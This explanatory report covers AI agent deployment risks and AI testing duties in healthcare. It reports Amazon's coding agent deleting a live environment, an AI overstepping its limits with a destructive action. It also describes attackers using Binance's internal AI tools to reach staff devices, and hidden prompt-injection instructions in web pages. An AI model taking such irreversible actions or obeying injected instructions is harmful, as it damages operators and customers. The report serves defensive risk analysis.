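An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks by acting on other software, so its errors can do damage directly, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer to a bank clerk has no effect until the clerk acts on it. In December 2025 Amazon engineers let an agent make changes to a live system, which then reportedly went down for 13 hours. In October 2026 thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance after using one of its AI tools to reach employees' computers. Amazon has blamed its access settings, and a Binance chief executive has suggested that overly broad access may have contributed. The evidence mostly supports these explanations, but managers also decided how fast to introduce the tools and how much access to allow.

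### How an error becomes an action

Suppose a company uses an agent to maintain its web servers. Each task takes 20 steps, such as reading a log or changing a setting, and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will complete about 82 tasks in 100 without a mistake. The harm from the other 18 depends on the agent's permissions. Engineers can discard failed attempts if the agent works only on a test copy of the system, but an agent with permission to delete the live customer database could wipe it out in a single failed task.

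Besides how accurate an agent is, a company needs to know what the agent can access, whether staff can undo its actions, and who checks those actions before the agent takes them.

| What the agent can do | Likely result of a mistake | How to undo it | Sensible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Wrong diagnosis or leaked information | Staff can correct a diagnosis but not a leak | Hide secrets and record what it reads |
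| Propose a code change | Flawed draft | Reject it | Ordinary code review |
| Change a live setting | Outage | Restore the old setting | Test first, then get a colleague's approval |
| Delete a live system | Long outage or lost data | Rebuild from backups, if they exist | Block by default |
| Move money | Financial loss | Often impossible | Fixed limits that the agent cannot change |

These controls are much older than AI agents. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the access needed for the job. Companies also use change control to alter live systems safely. Typically, an engineer tests a change on a copy of the system, a colleague approves it, and the team releases it gradually, with a way to reverse it.

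Asking a person to approve every step would not work for long. At 100 tasks a day, the agent in the example would make 2,000 requests, and the person answering them would soon stop reading them, as nurses may with sepsis alerts. It is better to block most dangerous actions automatically and save human judgement for the few that staff can't easily reverse.

Reviewers may not keep up with the changes that agents write. If agents write 40 changes a day and each takes 15 minutes to review properly, the reviews take ten hours. The company can add reviewers, accept fewer changes or review less carefully. If it reviews less carefully, some of the time the agents appear to save comes from reduced checking.

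### Amazon's coding agent

Amazon both sells and uses Kiro, a coding agent that its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), launched in July 2025. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AWS had suffered at least two outages involving its own AI tools. Four people familiar with the matter described one that happened in December 2025. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, engineers had used Kiro to make changes, and the agent's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran. The outage mainly affected China.

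Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It accepted that there had been an interruption but disputed its importance and its cause.

| | Financial Times sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | 13-hour interruption to a system that customers used | Brief interruption to one service in one of 39 regions |
| Number of incidents | At least two | One at AWS |
| Cause | Engineers let the agent act without intervening | A misconfigured role gave an engineer too much access |
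| Part played by AI | The agent chose to delete the environment | A "coincidence" |

The affected service was Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. Such an outage can last for hours without doing much harm, so the two descriptions of its extent conflict less than they seem to. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, a copy of the Financial Times report, notes that both incidents were far less severe than the 15-hour AWS outage of October 2025. Amazon traced the October outage to two automated processes that interfered with each other, which is close to what Perrow meant by a normal accident.

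The second incident is less clear. Amazon told the newspaper that the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false", according to The Stack. Both statements could be true if the incident affected another part of Amazon, but neither explains its cause or seriousness.

Both accounts come from interested parties. Amazon sells Kiro and would rather customers blamed a setting than the product. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and staff who dislike an AI programme have a reason to emphasise its failures. But both accounts agree on the most useful point, that the access controls were too weak.

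Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated the AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. In both incidents, the engineers did not need the second person's approval that would normally be required. Amazon said that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, but that the engineer in December had "broader permissions than expected". Kiro's default is a weak safeguard here because the person authorising the action may be the one who set the task and expects the agent to do it correctly.

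After the December outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory, according to The Decoder. The new requirement fits Amazon's diagnosis, since a colleague might well have asked why a routine change required deleting the environment. It also supports a senior employee's view that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable", because Amazon normally requires two people to approve a change and so already knew the risk of relying on one.

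### Whether "user error" is a good explanation

Amazon argues that the misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool, or with no tool at all. That is true of the access setting. In 2017, with no AI involved, an Amazon engineer mistyped a command and removed far more storage servers than intended, which disrupted many websites.

But Amazon treated that mistake as partly a flaw in the tool, which it changed to remove servers more slowly and to prevent it from taking a system below its minimum capacity. By the same standard, one engineer's permissions, however broad, should not be enough to let Kiro delete a live environment. Without such a limit, calling an incident "user error" can create a moral crumple zone, in which an engineer takes the blame for access that someone else may have configured.

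The argument also leaves out how often a person would have made the same choice. An experienced engineer with permission to delete an environment would usually look for a smaller repair first. If agents choose drastic repairs more often than engineers do, giving them the same permission is more dangerous. Amazon could test this by comparing the actions that agents and engineers propose for similar faults, including proposals that reviewers reject.

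A better model might have prevented the December outage, but narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion whatever the model did, and peer review would probably have stopped it too. Both safeguards were more dependable than a better model, and Amazon already knew how to use them.

### A target for using AI every week

The role of Amazon's push for adoption is harder to establish. Engadget reports that the company had a goal of 80% weekly use of its AI tools. Such a target can be sensible, because people often abandon a new tool before they learn to use it well, and managers can't compare tools unless enough people try them.

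The target is risky because it counts only use. Asking Kiro to explain old code and letting it change a live service both help to meet it. The target gives a team that is short of time a reason to use the agent, but no reason to wait for a reviewer. Managers may then see adoption rise without noticing that the extra use is in riskier work.

There is no public evidence that anyone used Kiro in December to meet the target, and the engineers may have thought it was the quickest way to do the job. To find out whether the target affected safety, Amazon could check whether teams under more pressure to meet it skipped more reviews or reversed more changes. Without that comparison, the target is only a plausible contributing cause.

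Penda Health's "left in red" rate was a better kind of measure, because it showed how clinicians responded to warnings. A software company could track what share of its agents' changes to live systems a second person reviewed, and how many the team had to reverse. It could also give agents an error budget. Once their mistakes had used it up, the company would block them from changing live systems until engineers had fixed the cause.

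### How thieves reached Binance's wallets

The Binance theft took about five months. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, but North Korea denied the accusation. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's incident report of 3 November, and *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds details about the credentials. The last column below is an assessment of which ordinary precautions might have helped.

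| Date in 2026 | What happened | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| June | An engineer looking for an AI coding product installed a tampered program | Installing software only from an approved source |
| September | A fake employer persuaded a second engineer to run a coding test on his work computer | Running outside code on an isolated machine |
| 20 October | The attackers used that computer and internal AI tools to reach two wallet engineers' devices | Limiting what the AI tools could reach |
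| 20 October | On one device they found a credential for deploying software | Credentials that expire quickly and do little on their own |
| 29 October | They used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers | Independent approval and fixed transfer limits |

In its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, Binance reported no evidence that the attackers had obtained the wallets' private keys. The attackers had reached the service that authorises transfers, so they may not have needed the keys. The transfers also bypassed the usual withdrawal process, so any safeguards that existed only there would not have stopped them.

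The attackers emptied five wallets holding 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes. A fixed limit on transfers can take effect in that time, which is too short for a committee to react. According to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), funds were still leaving nearly four hours after the first theft. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. Binance promised to cover customers' losses, but this did not make the transfers reversible.

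The company had caught the first intrusion, replaced the engineer's computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he did and who his colleagues were. After this near miss, a company preoccupied with failure would have treated the whole wallet team as a target and set stricter limits on what any one of their computers could do.

### What the AI tool contributed

The incident report established that the attackers used internal AI tools on 20 October. EconoTimes does not report what access the tools had or who had approved it. If the tools could reach computers that the second engineer could not, they may have been essential to the theft. If they only helped the attackers use access they already had, removing them might only have slowed the attack.

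Yi He, Binance's co-chief executive, acknowledged on 28 November that the company had loosened some permissions during its push to adopt AI that year, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026) reports that she also said the theft might be linked to overly broad access granted when Binance introduced its internal AI tools. The final technical cause had not yet been established.

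This is better evidence about the pace of adoption than exists for Amazon. Since a breach in 2019, Binance had followed a "zero-trust" approach, which keeps departments separate and does not assume that anyone inside the company is safe. This could have limited the damage, but by Yi He's account Binance relaxed parts of it to introduce AI. Executives rarely volunteer that their own programme weakened security. Even so, blaming "the AI push" may be more comfortable than admitting to undetected malware or a powerful credential left on an engineer's computer, both of which also contributed.

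The security executive Ori Segal thinks the AI tool was the only new element in the Binance hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he says the poisoned software, the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and an "over-broad deployment permission" were all familiar. "None of it required a model," he said. In his view, most cybersecurity experts have spent years asking how attackers could use AI, but few have considered attackers using the victim's AI.

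Segal is persuasive about what was new, but that does not make the AI tool the main cause, since any of several older precautions could have stopped the attack. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were* Vibe Coding, puts more weight on the June engineer's wish to have AI write code for him. The engineer's interest in AI gave the attackers an opening, but a malicious advertisement for any other popular program could have done the same.

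Nothing made public so far suggests that the model malfunctioned, and it may have done exactly what a legitimate engineer would have wanted. If so, greater accuracy would not have helped, and a more capable tool might have been more useful to the thieves. Adopters therefore need to test what someone with a stolen account could make an agent do, as well as whether the agent completes its tasks correctly.

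### Reporting a mistake to an employer

Segal also gives one reason warnings of such an attack may arrive late. An engineer who reports a suspected fake job interview has to admit to looking for another job and to running the interviewer's code on a company computer. Segal has no information that this happened at Binance, but the incentive to keep quiet exists at any company. He recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish people who report such mistakes. His company sells software for spotting suspicious activity in video calls, but this advice costs nothing to follow and does not require that software.

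Binance has taken a harsher approach to at least one kind of mistake. After the theft it ran a simulated attack on its staff, and seven people failed. InternetUA reports that each received a serious warning and was told that failing again could lead to dismissal. Such drills are sensible, and a company that holds other people's money can expect care from its staff, but an employee who has been warned has a strong reason to hide a real mistake. Reason's just culture would protect someone who reports an honest mistake quickly, while the company can still limit the damage.

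The company's other changes address the access problem more directly. It rebuilt the wallet system and the internal AI tools, and plans to give staff only the information they need for their jobs. It is setting up isolated environments on company devices and has invited three outside security firms to conduct audits. The audits will be more informative if they cover who could grant the AI tools access and whether anyone objected when the company loosened its rules.

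### Where ordinary change control falls short

Ordinary change control would very probably have prevented Amazon's December outage. At Binance, it might have stopped the last stage of the attack if the second approval came from someone whose computer the attackers did not control. It would have been less effective against the attackers' movement between computers on 20 October, because such movement does not necessarily involve a change that anyone has to approve. Stopping that stage required limits on access and someone watching for unusual activity.

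Agents also make some old shortcuts, such as sharing accounts, more dangerous. If an agent uses an engineer's account, the records may not show which of them deleted a file, much as records at the US veterans' health service did not show which notes a chat tool had written. Giving each agent its own account solves this, lets the company grant the agent less access than the engineer has, and lets staff shut off the agent without locking out the engineer.

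An agent may also read a web page or message that contains hidden instructions from an attacker, and act on them. Reviewing the agent's code beforehand would not reveal such an attack. It is safer to assume that the agent will sometimes follow the wrong instructions, and to prevent it from taking irreversible actions.

These precautions matter more as agents take on other work. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors in February 2026 that agents were writing about half of the company's code and that the company was deploying them to pay and reconcile invoices, according to The Stack. An agent that pays invoices can move money, so a review designed for software changes will not be enough. American guidance on models does not cover agents, so banks cannot rely on it to decide what review they need.

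There is little evidence on how many companies have such controls, and the Deloitte report's figure for agents is based on companies' own judgement. It would be more useful to ask companies how many of their agents can change live systems, what share of those agents' actions last month a second person approved, and how long it would take to revoke the agents' access. A company that cannot answer is in much the same position as the hospitals that could not say whether anyone had tested their models.

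## Who should catch the flaws: adopters, vendors or regulators

Hospitals and companies that cannot say whether anyone has tested their AI have often assumed that somebody else did. America's main hospital accreditor wants adopters to test. Hospitals and their lawyers increasingly want vendors to take on more of the duty, because vendors know how the systems work. Others want a regulator or shared laboratory to test each product once for everyone. A fourth group thinks testing keeps useful systems from patients for too long.

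### Testing by adopters

*Guidance on the Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), sets out the American case for testing by adopters. The reasoning is that hospitals often use tools built elsewhere, that outside bodies may not review those tools consistently, and that an update or a change in the data can alter how they perform. Only the hospital sees this happen to its own patients. The guidance, which CHAI (2025) announced on 17 September 2025, has seven parts, covering governance, patient privacy, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, risk and bias, and staff training.

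Under the guidance, a hospital should put someone with technical expertise in charge of AI, keep its board informed, and get the vendor to warn it of updates that might need an unplanned check. It should check tools that inform clinical decisions more often than those that only help with documentation. That is a sensible use of limited time, but a hospital could easily class AI scribes as documentation tools, even though a scribe can record the wrong drug, as many did in Ontario's test.

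Epic's sepsis alarm is the best evidence for local testing. The right alert threshold differed so much between hospitals that Epic could not have recommended a single one in its manual.

The main objection is that most adopters can't do the work. Robert Califf, then head of the Food and Drug Administration, said in 2024 that he did not believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm used in clinical care (Becker's Hospital Review, 2025). Taken literally, this was too strong, since Michigan and others had published validation studies. But Califf was concerned with whether AI improves patients' health, which none of the sepsis studies established. A JAMA article summarised by OR Manager (2025) warned that a small community hospital is more likely to buy a finished product and trust the vendor's assurances. Only 44% of health systems have a dedicated platform for testing AI before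 rollout, according to the Illinois Health and Hospital Association's *Most health systems lack dedicated AI testing platforms*.

The guidance could also affect hospitals' legal liability, even though the lawyers Yoo, Ratican and colleagues describe it as non-binding in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. The viewpoint *New guidance on responsible use of AI* notes that such guidance can inform what courts regard as reasonable care, so a doctor who is sued could cite it to argue that the hospital was responsible. A hospital that could not afford the checks might then be liable for failing to meet a standard it had never agreed to.

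In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate for organisations that use AI responsibly. It does not certify individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. Its officials told Healthcare Dive that they had considered prescribing who should oversee AI at each hospital, but dropped the idea because at a small hospital the chief operating officer may also do maintenance and draw blood. Letting each organisation decide what oversight looks like keeps the certificate within reach of small hospitals, but it also means patients can't tell from the certificate how thoroughly anyone tested a particular tool. A large New Jersey network, which probably needed the help less than most, earned the first certificate in July, according to Hackensack Meridian Health's *HMH becomes first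 health system to earn responsible use of AI* (2026).

### What vendors know and what they sign

People who want vendors to do more argue that vendors can see things adopters cannot. Epic chose the training data and the definition of sepsis for its first model, so it was best placed to notice that the model relied partly on doctors' own treatment orders. A correction by Epic could also have reached hundreds of hospitals at once. Shah, a lawyer who advises hospitals, says in Epstein Becker Green's *Alaap B. Shah featured in PYMNTS on building defensible AI governance* that developers often have the logs and performance data a hospital would need to explain a failure.

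Contracts usually shift responsibility back towards the buyer. Foley & Lardner's *AI Contracts in Health Care* observes that vendors present their products as only tools, while health care providers increasingly expect vendors to stand behind them. The terms below come from three other law-firm guides: Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist*, ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* and Foley & Lardner's *5 Key Contracting Considerations for Digital Health Companies Working with AI Vendors*.

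| What vendors often seek | What it could mean for a hospital |
|---|---|
| No warranty that the output is accurate | A wrong drug in a note may not breach the contract |
| No responsibility for outputs, particularly if the buyer has customised the model | Adapting the model locally may cost the hospital its protection |
| Protection only for "authorized" or "intended" uses | No protection when staff find a new use for a chat tool |
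| A limit on liability, sometimes tied to the fees paid | A cheap tool can leave the hospital with almost all of a large loss |

Suppose a clinic pays $20,000 a year for an AI scribe, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees. If a faulty note leads to a $1 million claim, the vendor pays at most 2% of it.

The second term discourages good practice, such as a hospital retraining a sepsis model on data from its own patients. A hospital with this clause in its contract would face less legal risk if it left the model alone or had the vendor tune it.

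Disclaimers do not remove liability, and Medical Economics (2026) reports that in most US states the physician remains responsible for any AI recommendation used in patient care. Morgan Lewis' *Terms and conditions may apply* (2026) advises hospitals to ask vendors for strong indemnities (promises to cover the hospital's losses) and the right to audit how vendors handle hospital data. These firms sell contract advice, and they describe the terms vendors ask for but not how often vendors get them. A large hospital group can probably negotiate, but a two-doctor clinic most likely signs the standard contract.

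Courts may shift some of the burden of catching flaws to vendors. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a California class action that Policyholder Pulse lists among recent AI lawsuits, job applicants are suing the company that supplied the screening software over alleged discrimination. If they win, other vendors will have a reason to test for bias even when their contracts disclaim liability for it.

Vendors can reply that they don't control how customers use their products. At Penda Health, only someone with access to the clinics could have seen that clinicians were leaving valid warnings unresolved. A vendor could also fairly refuse to pay for a clinical error in a note that a doctor drafted with an office chatbot. Making vendors fully liable might make adopters less careful, since someone else would bear the loss. These arguments are about who should pay, and they don't justify keeping test results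 and logs from a customer who needs them to run its own checks. Hospitals also want to know what vendors owe them as systems change, and Dyrda (2026) asked medical informatics chiefs at Endeavor Health and Johns Hopkins about this in *‘AI is a living organism’*.

### What insurers will cover

An adopter that can't recover a loss from its vendor may turn to its insurer. Most general liability policies used to make no mention of AI, so they may have covered it by default. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional clauses that remove this cover. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions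 for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI, which covers systems that are trained on data and can create "content or responses". An AI scribe clearly fits this definition, but a model that only produces a risk score might not, and insurers and customers may end up in court over it.

It is hard to tell how widespread the exclusions are. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reports that five large insurers, including Chubb and AIG, had filed to use these clauses or their own equivalents by April. A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states. But a filing only lets an insurer use a clause, so these figures don't establish the headline's claim that thousands of policies contain the exclusion. In July the Verisk executive Joe Lam, who helped write the clauses, told Insurance Journal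 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

Another insurer, Berkley, has an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect companies and their directors against claims of mismanagement or professional error. The exclusion extends to a customer's own AI policies and procedures, and to the customer's failure to notice that content from someone else was AI-generated. A company with this exclusion could be uninsured for poor oversight of AI as well as for the AI's mistakes.

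Hospitals usually insure clinical errors under separate malpractice policies, so the general liability clauses matter less to them than to many other adopters. According to Jones Day's *AEye on coverage* (2026), cyber or property insurance may still cover some losses. But Rosanes (2026) reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that no state-licensed insurer sells a replacement for the excluded cover.

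In principle, an adopter whose insurance excludes AI risks should take more care if it has read the exclusion, because it bears those losses itself. Insurers could do more for safety by pricing the risk than by excluding it. A discount for hospitals that run a silent trial, for example, would give finance directors a reason to pay for one. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal, expects that some insurers may charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them.

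### Certification and shared tests

A hospital that hires a doctor relies on her state licence rather than testing her medical knowledge from scratch. The JAMA article summarised by OR Manager notes that no agency does the same job for AI. Suppose 500 hospitals want the same product and a proper test costs each $40,000. Together they would spend $20 million, mostly to answer the same questions. A shared laboratory could run a far better test for $1 million and publish the results.

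Shared testing can work. Ontario's test found errors in every approved AI scribe, which a single clinic choosing one scribe could not have done, although those errors counted for little in the scoring. Official approval is currently a less reliable guide because researchers have evaluated the clinical effectiveness of very few cleared devices.

However, a certificate describes one version of a product under test conditions. An individual hospital would have learned very little from a certificate based on the average accuracy of Epic's original sepsis model. Approval can also discourage further scrutiny, as the ombudsman's report did for Robodebt.

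Certification also cannot fix a problem in the adopter's own organisation. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that most safety failures also stem from the way organisations identify and address risks. They add that some organisations deploying AI lack effective safety measures, and that audits of organisational safety "are not common". More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on the document, but its claim about most safety failures is a judgement, not based on a count. The best evidence on adopters comes from public auditors and inspectors, who uncovered the problems in Ontario, at the US veterans' health service and in Rotterdam. Few private hospitals or companies face anyone with the same power to inspect them and publish the results, which fits the document's point that such audits are uncommon.

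### How European law divides the duties

The EU's AI Act gives work to all three parties. Vendors of "high-risk" systems must show that their products meet the Act's requirements, and public authorities supervise the market. European Commission's *Article 26* lists the duties of adopters, which the Act calls deployers. They must:

- follow the vendor's instructions for use
- give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
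- make sure that any input data they control is relevant and representative
- monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months
- suspend it and tell the vendor and the authorities if they have reason to think it poses a risk
- inform workers before using it in the workplace, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them.

The duty to suspend fills a gap, because adopters elsewhere have few rules on when to withdraw a model. But it applies only when an adopter has reason to suspect a risk, and an adopter that measures nothing may never find a reason. Article 26 also does not explicitly require adopters to test the system on their own cases before use. Adopters monitor the system based on the vendor's instructions, so they are likely to monitor it poorly if those instructions are poor.

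None of these duties apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of them were due to begin, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or public services, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that businesses needed more time because many of the technical standards and guidelines are unfinished. That is a good reason to give vendors more time, since they need to know what to test against, but a weaker one for adopters, because a hospital can keep logs and choose someone to switch a system off without a European standard. The amendment also softened the rule on staff knowledge of AI, which organisations must now support rather than ensure.

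### Which party can find which flaw

Several flaws in the cases would have been much cheaper for one party to find than for the others.

| Flaw | Best placed to find it | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's first model relied on doctors' treatment orders | Vendor | Count only predictions made before treatment |
| Scribes recorded the wrong drug | Shared testing body | Give every product the same recordings |
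| Toronto's kidney model failed on a new image format | Adopter | Silent trial |
| Penda's clinicians left sound warnings unresolved | Adopter | Track what staff do after a warning |
| Thieves used Binance's AI tools to reach staff computers | Adopter | Test what a stolen account could do |

Adopters appear most often because many flaws arise only when a product is used with local data, staff and permissions. But each adopter's task is much easier if it can rely on the vendor and a shared laboratory to catch the rest. A two-doctor clinic can't run a silent trial of an AI scribe. It can compare 50 draft notes with what the doctors remember of the visits, but that will be the scribe's only test if nobody else has tested it.

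Deciding who should pay for testing is harder than deciding who should do it. US bank regulators expect banks to test the models they buy, and the White House expects the same of federal agencies, but these organisations can hire people to do the work. Asking the same of a rural hospital without funding a shared testing service would mostly produce paperwork.

### How quickly hospitals adopt AI

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that caution would slow the adoption of AI in dangerous settings, however capable it became. They distinguished inventing AI methods from developing products and from adoption, which depends on how fast people and organisations change. Complex models are hard to interpret and may fail in untested conditions, so organisations want evidence from real use. They can expand that use only gradually where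 mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor cited Epic's sepsis model as one example of a tool that fell short in practice. They expected adoption in safety-critical fields to lag far behind invention, and thought the lag would give institutions time to adapt.

Adoption in 2026 supports only part of this argument. In an American Medical Association survey, 81% of physicians had adopted AI (Garewal, 2026, *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*), and 93% of health systems had deployed it (Pennic, 2026, *CCM and KLAS Research Report*). CommonSpirit, an American hospital chain, runs about 250 AI tools (iccn, *The deployment has already happened*).

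But the same newsletter cites an audit by ARISE, a Stanford and Harvard project, which concluded that hospitals routinely use fewer than 15% of the cleared AI devices they have bought. According to Missouri Rural Health Information Center's *New CIO Report* (2026), which summarises a survey of just over 60 technology leaders, 4% of health systems have expanded AI with measurable results. Problems other than safety can hold them back. In *Healthcare struggles to scale AI past pilot stage* (Hughes, 2026), a Google Cloud executive blames unpredictable costs and technical complexity.

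Hospitals seem slow to adopt devices that they must install and fit into clinical work, but quick to adopt scribes and chat tools that staff can start using straight away. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fits the devices well but the veterans' health service poorly, because chat tools entered clinical work there without the checks that should have slowed them down. Narayanan and Kapoor might answer that drafting notes is not a safety-critical task, though other doctors rely on those notes.

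Hospitals have also come to regret some early AI purchases. Bruce (2026), in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, reports that technology leaders are dropping tools that patients ignored or that Epic's features made redundant. Muhammad Siddiqui, chief information officer of Reid Health in Indiana, says in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI regrets?* that "a promising tool is not a good enough reason to start." Dyrda (2026), in *Health systems invest billions in AI but clinical leaders aren’t sold*, reports that clinical leaders at major health systems still think investment is outpacing strategic discipline.

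*The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, 2026) reports that technology chiefs at Reid Health, Mass General Brigham and elsewhere still refuse to deploy certain tools. Leaders are especially wary of AI that works without human supervision. In a survey reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI*, 62.5% of respondents named misinterpreted data as the top risk of such systems, and 75% relied on people to validate AI output. Every published percentage is a multiple of 12.5%, so the survey may have had very few respondents. The leaders' worry is reasonable, but clinicians often miss AI errors, so adding a human reviewer removes only part of the risk.

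### What waiting costs

Those who think hospitals are too cautious point out that patients also suffer when a good system arrives late. Most of the evidence for this is weak. In the Missouri centre's summary, 94% of technology leaders said delay would put their organisation at a competitive disadvantage, but that is a belief about business and doesn't measure harm to patients. AMA's *AI moving fast health systems need guardrails* quotes a speaker who said an AI agent phoning patients cut colonoscopy no-shows and cancellations by 40% in 30 days. If a hospital normally loses 200 appointments a month this way, a five-month delay would mean about 400 more missed examinations. One programme's figure is much weaker evidence than a trial, but a long wait is hard to justify for a tool that only makes reminder calls.

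Penda's studies allow a better estimate of the effect of delay. Its clinics handled about 15,000 visits a month, and the share with a treatment error was about eight percentage points lower with the AI assistant. A month's delay at every clinic would have meant about 1,200 more visits with a treatment error in the notes. The effect on patients is less certain. If the later trial's range applied to all 15,000 visits, the delay could have led to between about 195 more treatment failures and 15 fewer.

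Waiting to use Epic's first sepsis model would have done much less harm. Keeping it off at Michigan might have delayed treatment for some patients, but it would have spared staff thousands of false alarms. In Toronto, the silent trial kept hundreds of wrong flags away from clinicians.

An adopter can't know without testing whether its system resembles Penda's assistant or Toronto's broken kidney model. The drawbacks of delay are therefore a better reason to test quickly than to skip testing. Good evidence may even speed adoption, since Bengio and colleagues report that doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents have become a barrier to using them.

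Once a silent trial has ruled out gross errors, a hospital can also choose at random which clinicians start using the system first, much as Penda did, so that half the patients benefit at once if the system works.
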